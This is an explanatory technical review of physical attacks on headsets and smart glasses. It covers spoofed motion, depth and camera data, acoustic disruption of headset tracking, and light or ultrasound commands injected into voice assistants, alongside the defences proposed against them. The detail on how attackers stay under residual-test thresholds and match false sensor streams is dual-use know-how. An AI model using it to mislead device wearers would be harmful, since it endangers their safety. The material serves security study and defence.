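The researchers used software to imitate both kinds of error and find out when people noticed them. When the virtual room moved at 80% of the wearer's real speed, only one of ten volunteers had noticed. When the virtual hand was up to 9 centimetres from the real one, two of ten had. These volunteers knew they should report anything odd, so ordinary users would probably notice less. The robot arm, however, went off course by about seven times those 9 centimetres, which an operator watching it could hardly miss. Participants in the live attacks wore ear defenders, so those tests can't show whether the equipment was audible.

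In the third test, 15 people rated their dizziness on a scale from 0 to 3 while the display shook. The average was 1.67, between mild and moderate. The researchers report no rating for the same people without the attack, and some people feel unwell in any virtual-reality headset.

The team also fed false motion data into three SLAM programs. In one of them, the mean position error rose from 0.149 to 0.404 metres. These figures may be unreliable. In most of the published pairs, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same set of measurements, so at least one of the two measures must be mislabelled or miscalculated.

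How far the results apply to wearable AI systems depends on what the wearer can see. Jiang and colleagues left out mixed-reality headsets because their wearers can see the real room and so are much less likely to walk into a wall. A navigation arrow that drifts by half a metre would be a more realistic danger for these wearers.

As a defence, the researchers added a vibration motor costing about $1. It buzzes when the motion sensors report movement, so during an attack the wearer feels a buzz that doesn't match their head movement. In a test with five volunteers, the average score for noticing the attack rose from 1.8 to 3.2 out of 4, while the score for immersion fell only from 2.8 to 2.6. But a score of 3 meant the volunteer reported a problem within 60 seconds, and the walk to the virtual target takes about two seconds. All five had also tried the headset without vibration first, so they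 may have recognised the attack the second time.

### How a depth sensor measures distance

A headset needs depth readings to decide, for example, whether a real table should hide part of a virtual arrow. Many depth sensors send out infrared light and time its return. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this.

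A pulsed sensor times a short flash directly. If the flash returns after *t* seconds, the distance is

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The 2 is there because the light covers the distance twice. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 1 nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, and an error of 10 nanoseconds changes it by 1.5 metres.

A phase-based sensor emits light whose brightness rises and falls *f* times per second. The returning light lags behind the emitted light by part of a cycle. This lag is the phase shift φ, and the distance is

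*d* = *c*φ/(4π*f*).

A lag of one full cycle looks the same as no lag, so the readings restart from zero every *c*/2*f* metres. At 100 megahertz this ambiguity range is 1.5 metres, and a wall 2 metres away produces the same reading as a wall half a metre away. Sensors commonly deal with this by measuring at a second frequency. At 80 megahertz the readings repeat every 1.875 metres, so the pair of readings repeats only every 7.5 metres.

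The sensor calculates the phase from several exposures in quick succession. With four exposures *A*₁ to *A*₄, each offset by a quarter of a cycle,

tan φ = (*A*₄ − *A*₂)/(*A*₁ − *A*₃).

Steady room light adds the same amount to every exposure, so subtracting one exposure from another removes it, although very strong light can still drown out the signal. Movement between exposures is harder to correct. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot sensors, reproduces both problems. A headset turns with its wearer's head, so it will produce some false depth readings even without an attack. Software that tolerates these errors may also tolerate false readings caused by an attacker.

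Stereo cameras measure depth without timing anything. Two cameras a distance *b* apart record the same feature at slightly different positions in their images. If the difference is δ pixels and the focal length is *F* pixels, the depth is

*Z* = *Fb*/δ.

If two cameras are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 500 pixels, the position of a feature 2 metres away differs by 25 pixels between their images. If the software pairs the wrong features and gets a difference of 50 pixels, it places the surface at 1 metre. Stereo cameras are less reliable on blank walls, which have few features to pair. Some sensors therefore project a pattern of infrared dots onto the scene and calculate depth from how far each dot has shifted.

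### Creating and erasing obstacles

A pulsed sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from other light that arrives while it waits, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a protected sensor chip. An attacker can create a point where there is no object by sending a pulse at the right moment, or erase a real point by flooding the sensor with pulses that hide the true echo. Researchers have done both to LiDAR, the laser depth sensor on many self-driving cars. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists phantom objects, missed objects and errors in the vehicle's own position among the results. A phase-based sensor cancels steady light, but it would not cancel light that flickers in step with the sensor's own light.

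Attacks on stereo cameras make the software pair the wrong features. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two light sources to create glare in the cameras of autonomous machines. When the software paired the glare from one source with the glare from the other, it calculated a false obstacle nearer or farther than the lights. The attack could also use lens flare, the orb that appears in an image when light reflects inside the lens.

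A headset might be able to recognise such an orb by its motion. The orb appears on the opposite side of the image from the light source, so when the wearer turns, it moves across the image in the opposite direction to real objects. Aiming a separate beam at each camera would also be difficult. When a head turns at 100 degrees per second, a lens 10 centimetres from the axis of rotation moves 1.7 centimetres in a tenth of a second, more than the width of a typical lens.

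Damage to a lens affects the camera wherever the wearer looks. In a test for *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one of the two cameras in an Intel RealSense, a commercial stereo sensor, and a clean cover over the other. The sensor's depth output then showed a dense false surface in one region of the scene, much closer than the real one. In further tests, two image-enhancement methods left roughly 30–45% of the depth shift in daylight. Training a depth model on scratched images didn't neutralise the attack once the researchers had redesigned the scratches for that model. An attacker would need a moment alone with the glasses, but the wearer would probably mistake the damage for everyday scratches.

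Mirrors can mislead a depth sensor without touching it or sending it any signal. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used them to create phantom objects in a car's LiDAR data and to hide real ones. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a filter that removes the phantoms. In six simulated scenes, it found at least 96.5% of the false points, and at least 97.7% of the points it removed were false. It removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack. These results are for streets, but homes and shops contain many more mirrors and glass doors, so a headset would need such a filter even without an attack.

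Some systems use a depth reading to detect photographs of a screen, which is flat even when the picture on it looks three-dimensional. Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, in *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, defeated this check with a mirror that reflects infrared light and lets visible light through. The colour camera recorded a picture on a monitor through the mirror, while the depth sensor measured the reflection of a cardboard figure with a matching shape. All 318 frames of a fake video, about ten seconds long, passed the check. The researchers propose capturing colour and depth with the same sensor and the same part of the spectrum, so that no mirror can separate them. Their apparatus stood on a tripod in front of a camera and would not work on a walking wearer, but it would suit someone who wants to make false recordings with their own glasses.

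An attacker who already controls software on the device can falsify depth readings without using light or mirrors. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies an attacker who replaces the sensor's depth readings with depth an AI model has estimated from the colour image. The system under attack checks where a device is by comparing three-dimensional points. The colour image is genuine, so the proposed detector has to find the forgery in the depth values and the shapes they produce.

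### What a false distance does to an overlay

A false depth reading could make a headset place a door's label 1.5 metres away when the door is 3 metres away. The label looks right at first because it lies in the same direction as the door. If the wearer steps 1 metre to the side, the label appears against the wall 1 metre from the door, and a wearer who follows it might try the wrong door.

False depth also disrupts occlusion, the hiding of virtual objects behind real ones. If the sensor places a real step too far away, the headset may draw a virtual object over it and cover the edge the wearer needs to see. If the sensor reports a surface that isn't there, the headset may hide a virtual arrow behind it.

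The most dangerous result is a missing warning. If a headset warns of obstacles within 1.5 metres, a 10-nanosecond timing error that makes everything seem 1.5 metres farther away would delay the warning until the wearer touched the obstacle. Jiang and colleagues describe obstacle recognition that combines a camera with a time-of-flight sensor, but they did not attack it. None of the depth experiments described here used a headset, so these consequences are inferred from the geometry and untested.

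### Light and radio waves aimed at cameras

A bright light or laser can hide part of a scene by saturating the camera's pixels, which then output their maximum value regardless of what is in front of them. Researchers have shown this mainly on car cameras. Glasses are harder to hit with a narrow beam because the lens is small and constantly moving. But a wearer usually asks the AI about a single photograph, so an attacker might need to hit the lens only once, at the right moment.

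Infrared light is harder to notice because people cannot see it, but camera sensors respond to some infrared wavelengths, which is why an infrared remote control appears to light up in some phone cameras. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of attacks on robots, lists infrared light as a way to manipulate a camera without people noticing. Most colour cameras have a filter that blocks much of it. Headsets, however, also track hand controllers by a known pattern of infrared LEDs, using cameras that must let infrared in, so they are probably more exposed than ordinary smart glasses. The only direct evidence is the preliminary test by Jiang and colleagues, who changed an avatar's movements by spoofing infrared cameras but published no measurements.

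Electromagnetic interference gets into a camera through the metal conductors between the image sensor and the processor. These act as small antennas, and a strong radio signal induces voltages in them that corrupt the image data and can put coloured stripes across the picture. Unlike light, a radio signal does not need a clear path to the lens.

The type of image sensor affects what an attacker can do. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) injected fine patterns into CCD sensors, an older design. The researchers tested two CMOS sensors for comparison and attributed the weakness to how CCD sensors are built. They also considered it unlikely that an attacker could produce arbitrary patterns outside ideal conditions. Phones and glasses generally use CMOS sensors, so the CCD results have little bearing on them. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection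 Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) covers CMOS cameras, whose cables can still pick up interference.

Metal shielding helps, but it needs openings for the lens and the cables. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) instead describes software that checks images for the marks interference leaves. A light check like this would suit glasses, which have little battery power to spare. None of these experiments used a wearable. The short cables in a spectacle frame may pick up less interference than those in a car or a laboratory set-up. The effect also depends on the distance and angle to the transmitter, which would change as the wearer moves.

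### Voice commands that nobody speaks

Attackers can also target the microphone in smart glasses, because a spoken phrase wakes the assistant and tells it what to do. Microphones turn the vibration of a thin membrane into a voltage, but light can also produce a voltage in them. *Light Commands* (2020) describes an attack that varies the brightness of a light to match the sound wave of recorded speech. The microphone turns the flicker into an audio signal, and the voice assistant responds as if someone had spoken. The attack worked on devices with Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, from more than 100 metres away and through clear windows. The researchers could also reach connected locks and cars through the assistants.

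Ultrasound can carry hidden commands too, because microphones are slightly nonlinear: their output contains a small part proportional to the square of the input. When two tones with frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂ arrive together, this squaring produces a tone at *f*₁ − *f*₂. Both original tones can be too high for people to hear while their difference falls within the range of speech, so the microphone picks up a command that bystanders can't hear. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that used this effect to control voice assistants, but they didn't test it on headsets.

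Light would be hard to use against someone walking, because the attacker has to keep it on the tiny opening of a head-worn microphone for the whole command. A person reading at a window or sitting on a train would be an easier target. Ultrasound spreads out, so it needs less precise aim, but it weakens quickly in air.

Wearers also have some protection that the owner of an unattended speaker lacks, because they would probably hear the glasses reply to a question they hadn't asked. That helps less if the command triggers an action at once. An assistant that can make purchases or send email, as Meta has announced for its glasses, would need to require confirmation that a second false command could not supply, such as a touch on the frame.

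### Checking that an echo is genuine

Sensors that emit light or sound are harder to deceive when their signal is unpredictable. Suppose a pulsed depth sensor shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 10 nanoseconds, while an attacker sends false echoes at a steady rhythm. The false distance will jump by up to 1.5 metres from one pulse to the next, while the measured distance to real surfaces will stay the same. *SoundFence* (2021) applied this idea to the ultrasonic sensors in cars. Many false echoes arrived when the sensor wasn't listening, and the others produced a distance that jumped back and forth. Genuine readings were unaffected.

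*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes a LiDAR chip that uses random values in a similar way. The chip changes them for every shot so that it can pick out its own echoes and ignore other light. Earlier sensors that marked their pulses only by timing remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted, so the new chip is designed to resist an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the values.

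PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, takes a different approach. Researchers introduced it in 2015, and it works in three steps:

1. The sensor stops emitting at a random moment.
2. It keeps measuring. Without its own signal to reflect, the reading should fall to the level of background noise.
3. If a stronger signal remains, someone else must be sending it, and the system raises an alarm.

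*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) reports successful tests on magnetic encoders, which measure how fast a part is turning. In some cases the system could keep working during an attack.

That same year, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) reported in *Sampling Race* that an attacker could completely bypass the check by watching the sensor's signal and stopping the attack as soon as that signal stopped. They demonstrated this on an infrared counter that monitors drops in a medical infusion pump, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. According to a course summary of *Sampling Race*, PyCRA's original design took a measurement every 5 microseconds, and the attacker's circuit could react in 2.8. The false signal was therefore gone before the next measurement.

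Faster sampling makes the attacker's task harder, but it may not help a depth camera, which collects light over a whole exposure. If the camera switches off its light for a 1-millisecond exposure and the attacker stops 2.8 microseconds later, the camera collects only 0.28% of the false light it otherwise would, which noise could easily hide. The summary also suggests shielding the sensor from outside signals, which is impossible for a headset that has to measure the room around it.

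The same attacker would be too slow to fake a nearby obstacle by responding to each pulse, because a reply 2.8 microseconds late would look like an object 420 metres away. To fake an obstacle in a room, the attacker would have to predict the next pulse, which random timing is meant to prevent. For pulsed depth sensors, random timing therefore looks more promising than switching the light off, although none of these studies tested either defence on a headset.

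Neither method protects an ordinary camera or microphone, because these sensors emit nothing. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes this as a basic limit of PyCRA. Headsets could still use the idea with their hand controllers by briefly switching off the controllers' infrared LEDs. If the tracking camera still detected the LED pattern, the light would have to be coming from another source.

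## Sound that shifts a headset's sense of its own position

Jiang and colleagues were able to make people overshoot a virtual target with ultrasound because motion sensors contain a part that sound can move. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exploited the same weakness in Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that lets the wearer see the real room. A tone from a small portable speaker made the headset's estimated position jump back to its starting point.

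The assumed attacker cannot touch the headset or read its sensor data, but can buy the same model and find out which sounds disturb it. Someone following the wearer could carry a speaker, or one could already be in the room. The attacker might also be the wearer, such as a player who wants to cheat in a game.

### Why sound moves an accelerometer

The accelerometer in a headset or phone is a chip containing a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind and bends the springs. If the springs have stiffness *k* and the mass *m* moves a distance *d*, the acceleration is

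*a* = *kd*/*m*.

The chip measures *d* electrically, and the reading is the same whatever moved the mass. Sound is a pressure wave, so it pushes on the mass too. The effect is normally negligible, but every mass on a spring has a resonant frequency at which it swings most readily. At that frequency, each small push adds to the last until the mass moves far enough to produce a false reading. Gyroscopes also rely on a small moving mass, so they have the same weakness.

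Researchers first used sound attacks against drones. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) reported that sound could disable the gyroscopes of commercial drones, which can make a drone crash. *WALNUT* (2017), by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and found that sound could produce false fluctuating readings in 75% of the models and false steady ones in 65%. The group used sound to add 2,100 false steps to a Fitbit in about 40 minutes. They also took a toy car controlled by tilting a phone and drove it forwards and backwards by playing a music file through the phone's own speaker, which disturbed its accelerometer.

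### How a fast vibration becomes a steady push

At resonance, the mass vibrates far faster than any head can move, but the vibration is hard to filter out because the chip reads the mass's position only at intervals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tone makes the mass vibrate 1,000 times per second and the chip takes 100 readings per second. The mass completes exactly ten vibrations between readings, so the chip always measures it at the same point in its swing. If the vibration adds 2 metres per second squared at that point, every reading is too high by 2, as if the headset were steadily speeding up.

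This effect is called aliasing. A vibration of frequency *F*, sampled *S* times per second, appears in the readings with the frequency

ε = *F* − *nS*,

where *n* is the whole number that brings ε closest to zero. In the example, ε = 1,000 − 10 × 100 = 0, which is a steady push. A tone of 1,001 vibrations per second would appear as a slow sway, once per second.

Keeping ε at zero is difficult because a chip's sampling rate drifts slightly. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a drift in *S* changes ε by *n* times as much. If the rate in the example rises from 100 to 100.1, the steady push starts reversing every half second and largely cancels out. Tu and colleagues still steered the readings of 17 of the 25 devices they tested by adjusting the sound as the false signal swung back and forth.

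False signals that fluctuate more slowly cause larger position errors. When Jiang and colleagues fed one SLAM program a false rotation that fluctuated five times per second, the position error was about three times as large as when an equally strong false rotation fluctuated 20 times per second.

Some chips have another fault that produces a steady false reading without aliasing. A very strong vibration overloads the amplifier, which then cuts off the signal's peaks. If it cuts more from one side than the other, the signal's average is no longer zero, and the reading shifts regardless of the sampling rate.

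### What a false push does to the pose estimate

Before attacking a real headset, Huang and colleagues simulated the effect on ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source SLAM program. They recorded camera images and motion data during a walk of about 4 metres over about ten seconds, then added a constant false acceleration to the motion data and left the images unchanged. An acceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared put the final position estimate about 1.1 metres off, and one of 4.1 put it about 1.8 metres off.

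Without a camera, the first of these false accelerations would have built up over the ten seconds to a position error (½*bt*²) of

½ × 2.1 × 10² = 105 metres.

The unattacked camera therefore removed about 99% of the error, but the remaining metre was still more than a quarter of the length of the walk. But an attacker would have trouble choosing the direction of the error. A false forward push moved the estimated position up or down, because the program combines the motion data with the images in a complicated way.

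When the false acceleration exceeded about 6.1 metres per second squared, the motion data no longer matched the images. ORB-SLAM3 lost track of its pose, started a new map and reset its position to the origin, where tracking had begun. The researchers call this jump a "snapback".

A repeat of the simulation used ILLIXR, an open research system for headsets, with a different SLAM program and recordings of more complicated movements. In one recording, a false acceleration of 1 metre per second squared shifted the estimated path to one side, and an acceleration of 2 made the estimated position diverge towards infinity. This SLAM program does not reset its pose when tracking fails. After a brief disturbance, the estimate stayed normal at first and went wrong long after the disturbance had ended, so a wearer might not connect the failure with a sound heard earlier.

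The constant push in these simulations is an assumption. When the researchers played tones to a real HoloLens 2, the readings mainly fluctuated more widely, while their average changed much less. They built a statistical model of such readings and fed its output to ORB-SLAM3, whose position estimate was then off by up to half a metre. With the strongest disturbance, an average of 6.1 metres per second squared, the estimate jumped back. But the researchers took the model's range of averages partly from earlier research on drones. They did not show that sound can hold a steady false push on a HoloLens 2 or lead its wearer a metre off course.

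### What real sound did to the HoloLens 2

To test the snapback repeatably, the researchers put the headset on a remote-controlled toy car. The car stood still for ten seconds, drove forward for ten seconds while the speaker played a tone, and stood still again in silence. After the car and the tone stopped, the headset's estimated position suddenly returned to the origin. This happened in over 90% of the repetitions, but the researchers don't say how many there were.

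The same tone had no effect when the headset was still. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stationary headset can filter out the disturbance as noise, but that the disturbance mixes with real motion when the headset is moving.

A snapback shifts every virtual object by the wearer's distance from the origin. Suppose the headset draws an arrow at a door 6 metres from the starting point, and the position resets after the wearer has walked 4 metres towards it. The door is now 2 metres away, but the arrow appears 6 metres ahead, 4 metres beyond the door. If the resets continue, the arrow seems to travel with the wearer. The researchers also saw virtual objects sometimes drift by a few tens of centimetres while the tone was playing.

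They used these two effects in four demonstrations:

- In a racing game controlled by moving the headset, the virtual car kept returning to the starting point.
- A virtual keyboard drifted upwards, partly out of view, and then dropped back, which could make the wearer press the wrong keys.
- A virtual wall that should have stayed in one place moved along with the headset and blocked a brochure on a noticeboard. An opaque wall would hide the brochure, while an invisible one would stop the wearer's hand gestures from reaching virtual content behind it.
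- An attacker wearing the headset carried a virtual bomb into another user's private office, although the app's rules should have kept it out.

Huang and colleagues illustrate each demonstration with images from the headset but report no success rates for them. The figure of over 90% applies only to the snapback itself. The keyboard result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that sound had no effect on a stationary headset, because Huang and colleagues class the person typing as stationary. Small head movements might explain the difference. The wall and bomb demonstrations also require an app to put those objects in the scene first.

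### What the wearer would see and hear

A wearer would hear the tone that disturbs the HoloLens 2's accelerometer as a loud, continuous whistle. The researchers played a rock song through the same speaker and judged that it largely hid the tone, and the snapback still occurred. The headset's gyroscope responds to a much higher tone, which many adults cannot hear, but the researchers did not produce a convincing visual effect with it.

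A wearer looking at the arrow would see it jump by several metres while the room stayed still. Someone who looked up a moment later might see only an arrow in a plausible but wrong place. A drift of 20 or 30 centimetres would be easy to mistake for ordinary tracking error. The snapback tests used a toy car instead of a wearer, so how people would react is unknown.

### Volume, distance and the type of headset

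The snapback stopped working when the speaker was below about half its maximum volume, presumably because the camera can correct the smaller errors that quieter sound causes. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers ran only five trials at each setting, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

The speaker was always 5 to 10 centimetres from the headset, closer than a stranger could normally hold one, and the experiments did not test the effect of distance. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so the same speaker produces a tenth as much pressure at 1 metre as at 10 centimetres. If its volume setting is proportional to pressure, an attack that fails at half volume would also fail at about twice the distance, which is 20 centimetres at most. An attacker farther away would need a stronger or more tightly focused source.

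Other studies have used such sources, and their results differ greatly between headsets.

| Headset | Study | Distance | Effect of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift | Tu and colleagues | up to 2.4 m | turned the wearer's view |
| HoloLens, first version | Tu and colleagues | speaker at the headset | very slight |
| HoloLens 2 | Huang and colleagues | 5–10 cm | snapback in over 90% of trials |
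| Meta Quest 3 | Huang and colleagues | 5–10 cm | no clear response |
| Meta Quest 2 | Jiang and colleagues | up to 2.2 m | estimated position drifted |

The 2.4 metres for the Oculus Rift is the greatest distance at which Tu and colleagues could detect any effect. They estimate that an attacker has to be within a third to half of that distance to control the readings, which would be about 0.8 to 1.2 metres. The range also depends on direction, and Jiang and colleagues reached 2.2 metres from the front left of the headset but only 1 metre from directly below.

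The Quest 3 may be less resistant than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues played it a series of tones and found no clear response, which they tentatively attribute to the casing or sensor placement. But Jiang and colleagues used ultrasound tuned to the device and disturbed its position tracking in most trials. A device that does not respond to a general search may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who has studied it more closely.

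The attack on the HoloLens 2 depends on the headset moving, but Tu and colleagues point out that an attacker would struggle to keep a sound beam on a moving target while adjusting the signal. A speaker in the device itself would avoid this problem. The researchers wrote an Android app that played ultrasound through a phone's own speaker while reading its gyroscope. In 32 seconds, the app rotated the phone's orientation in Google Maps by slightly more than a full circle, although the phone had not turned. Headsets and smart glasses also have speakers close to their motion sensors, so a malicious app might be able to do the same to them, though none of these studies tested this.

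### Keeping the sound out of the readings

The most direct defence is to wrap the sensor in material that absorbs sound. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscopes in which 12 millimetres of metal microfibre cloth easily reduced the false signal by 65%, and by up to 90%. Against the HoloLens 2, a 65% reduction would have brought the speaker below its half-volume threshold, if the accelerometer benefited as much as the gyroscopes did. An attacker could make up for a 65% reduction with about three times the sound pressure. A 12-millimetre layer on each side of a chip also adds 2.4 centimetres of thickness, which might fit in a headset but not in the arm of a pair of glasses.

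A better filter takes up less space. Chips usually have a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. It must act before the chip samples the signal, because after sampling the vibration looks like slow movement. Tu and colleagues found that many chips with such a filter are still vulnerable, possibly because it lets through frequencies that are too high. According to Trippel and colleagues, each fix has a drawback. Lowering the filter's frequency limit prevents the sensor from measuring fast movements, a sharper filter needs more components, and stiffer springs, which raise the resonant frequency, make the sensor less sensitive. Chips whose amplifier overloads need one that tolerates stronger signals or an additional filter in front of it.

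Randomised sampling removes the regular timing that aliasing depends on. If the chip in the earlier example waits a random fraction of a vibration cycle before each reading, it measures the mass sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, and the errors average out. A related method takes two readings half a cycle apart. If the first is too high by 2, the second is too low by 2, and their average is correct. Real head movement hardly changes in that time, so averaging preserves it.

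Trippel and colleagues tried both methods on two bare accelerometers connected to a small computer, and each method weakened the false signal. Neither works against an overloaded amplifier. Both methods also require software to control when the sensor takes its readings, but many chips do their own sampling and don't allow this. Tu and colleagues add that irregular timing makes the measurements slightly less accurate, and that these errors could build up. They suggest varying the sampling rate instead, so that an attacker cannot predict ε, but they did not test this.

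Huang and colleagues mention a design that samples the same signal at several rates at once. A vibration of 1,000 cycles per second looks steady at 100 readings per second but appears to fluctuate ten times per second at 90 readings per second. True head movement looks the same at both rates, so a mismatch between the two sets of readings reveals the attack. The design's developers tested it on standalone sensors, not on a headset.

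Manufacturers have to make most of these changes before the device is sold. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, therefore tried to reconstruct the correct readings from the corrupted ones, so that a drone under attack could continue to its destination. A headset would also benefit, but it has to place objects to within centimetres, which is a stricter requirement than staying in the air. Of these groups, only Jiang and colleagues tried a defence against sound on a headset. They added a vibration motor, which alerts the wearer but does not correct the pose.

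### Recovering without a reset

The snapback is harmful because the headset responds to a tracking failure by resetting to a position that is almost certainly wrong. Removing the reset is not enough, because the program in ILLIXR has no reset and its error grows without limit. A safer headset would have to detect the failure and stop relying on the motion sensor.

*Banshee* (2026), a study of acoustic attacks on the stabilised cameras of drones, describes a defence. Software estimates the camera's movement from its images alone and compares the result with the gyroscope's readings. The two normally agree but diverge during an attack, and the system then limits how fast the camera mount can turn. This made attacks succeed less often, but it may worsen tracking even when there is no attack.

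A headset that has lost its position could hide its overlays, tell the wearer, and look for familiar features in the map before drawing anything again. For navigation, showing no arrow is safer than showing one that points past the door. Huang and colleagues suggest spatial anchors, a cloud service that could tie virtual objects to real places so that they cannot move just because the pose has changed. They did not test this, and none of these studies tested a safer recovery on a headset. Such a recovery also depends on genuine camera images, so an attacker who corrupts those as well could mislead it.

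## Attacking two sensors at once, and the limits of cross-checking

Sound made the HoloLens 2 lose track of its position because the motion data no longer matched the camera images. An attacker who also controlled the images could remove that mismatch. Chandio, Bashir and Anwar tried this on recordings from a HoloLens 2 in *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking*. They shifted the estimated position by 32 metres by altering camera and motion data together.

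Their example is a jogging app in which the wearer follows a virtual partner along a set route. If the headset overestimates the jogger's speed, the app prompts the jogger to slow down. Chandio's *Towards Secure and Immersive Mixed Reality* illustrates this with a partner that slows from 2.0 to 1.8 miles per hour. If the headset gets the heading wrong, the partner leaves the route and the jogger may follow.

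The assumed attacker carries a smartphone, stays near the jogger, and has already got a malicious app onto the headset. The app reads the sensors and intercepts camera frames before they reach the tracking software, while sound from the phone's speaker disturbs the IMU. The attacker has also practised on a similar headset.

### Why the two false signals have to match

Suppose a jogger runs at 2 metres per second, and the attacker removes camera frames so that the scenery seems to pass at 2.2. If the motion data still shows 2, the two distance estimates diverge by 20 centimetres every second, and the tracking software can give the camera less weight. If the motion data also shows 2.2, the estimates agree and nothing in the data reveals the error.

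The timing has to match too. If the false motion data starts half a second after the false images, the two estimates differ by 10 centimetres, and a delay of 1.5 seconds increases the difference to 30 centimetres. Direction matters even more. If the images show a 10-degree turn to the left and the motion data shows a 10-degree turn to the right, the estimates differ by 20 degrees, twice as much as if the attacker had left the IMU alone.

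Manipulations of the two streams are awkward to match because the sensors run at different rates. In the recordings, the cameras delivered 5 to 30 frames per second and the IMU delivered 12 to 20 readings per second. Chandio and colleagues used whichever sensor was slower at the time as the reference, so that each manipulation covered the same period in both streams.

Software might also notice a break within a single stream. If a frame is dropped while the jogger turns a corner, the frames on either side of the gap look very different, but on a straight path they look much the same. The attack therefore measures how similar each frame is to the one before. It starts only when the camera and IMU data are both changing little, alters a short run of frames, and stops if the scene changes. A defender could use the same similarity measure to look for the attack.

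### How far the path moved

Microsoft has not published the HoloLens 2's tracking method, so the researchers tested one substitute, Select-Fusion. This neural network combines images with motion data and relies less on whichever gets worse. They trained it on three quarters of about 2.5 hours of indoor and outdoor recordings and tested it on the rest.

Attacking both streams moved the estimated path by more than the sum of the two separate effects, each of which was small. With runs of ten altered frames, the position shifted by 32 metres and the heading by 1.5 radians, or about 86 degrees. The estimated speed changed by up to 0.3 metres per second. The attack was sensitive to mistakes. When a fifth of the manipulations failed, the speed rose from 2.0 to 2.1 metres per second instead of the intended 2.2.

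The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is weaker. The HoloLens 2's own checks are not public either, so the researchers chose the system check themselves. They compared how similar neighbouring frames were with and without the attack, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. Their four attacks scored 0.05 to 0.07, while altering 10% of the frames regardless of the scene scored 0.13. But a crude schedule that attacked at regular intervals also scored 0.07, although it altered fewer frames.

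A value of 0.07 may still be large enough to detect. It would be significant at the 1% level with 1,100 independent frames in each sample, or about a minute of video. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so a real check would need more video, as well as a clean recording of a similar scene.

A larger gap in the evidence is that this check compares each stream only with itself. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists frame-to-frame checks among the defences for drones, along with checks that two different sensors agree on the geometry of a scene. Chandio and colleagues tested only frame-to-frame checks. Select-Fusion weighs the camera against the IMU, but it outputs a pose, not an alarm. Chandio and colleagues' results show that an attacker can mislead a tracker that fuses two sensors, but not whether explicitly comparing the sensors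 would have caught the attack.

### What the study assumed

Huang and colleagues point out that the study used recorded datasets and assumed, without testing it on a device, that the attacker could control the IMU stream with sound. Chandio and colleagues relied on earlier demonstrations of both halves of the attack and did not repeat them.

The assumption about sound is demanding because the attack has to strengthen, weaken or reverse the motion readings in step with the camera frames. Huang and colleagues say such fine control is difficult in practice because the sensor sits inside the headset and the surroundings keep changing.

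The paper also contradicts itself about the attack that makes the jogger seem faster. In one passage the attack strengthens the motion readings, and in another it weakens them. Either change could affect a neural network that has learned to associate hard footfalls with speed. A conventional tracker, which adds up acceleration, would probably respond less, because average acceleration at a steady pace is close to zero and scaling the readings up or down barely changes the total.

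The 32 metres are therefore an error in a calculated path, and no jogger actually strayed from a route. Someone wearing a HoloLens 2 can still see the street, so they would be unlikely to follow a virtual partner into an obstacle, though they might follow it down the wrong street.

### How a residual test works

Cross-checking means comparing a sensor's readings with those of other sensors, or with a prediction based on them, and rejecting readings that disagree too much. The usual test starts from the residual *r* = *z* − *ẑ*, where *z* is the measured position and *ẑ* is the predicted one.

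A residual of 10 centimetres may be normal for one system and alarming for another, so the test also needs the residual's expected covariance, *S*. This is a small table of numbers that gives the usual size of the error along each axis and how far errors on different axes occur together. It combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. The test calculates

*d*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*

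and flags the reading if *d*² exceeds a threshold. Here *r*ᵀ is the residual written as a row and *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*. The result is a single number, the squared size of the residual relative to its normal size.

Take a headset that tracks its position on the floor with a standard error of 5 centimetres along each of two axes, and suppose the two errors are unrelated. The formula then becomes

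*d*² = (*r*ₓ² + *r*ᵧ²)/25.

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, *d*² stays below 9.21 in 99% of updates, so 9.21 is a 99% threshold. A sudden jump of 30 centimetres along one axis gives 900/25 = 36, and the test flags it. An offset of 10 centimetres gives 100/25 = 4 and passes. The test accepts any measurement within about 15 centimetres of the prediction.

The attacker's margin grows when tracking is less certain. If darkness or fast movement doubles the standard error to 10 centimetres, the same 30-centimetre jump gives 900/100 = 9 and passes.

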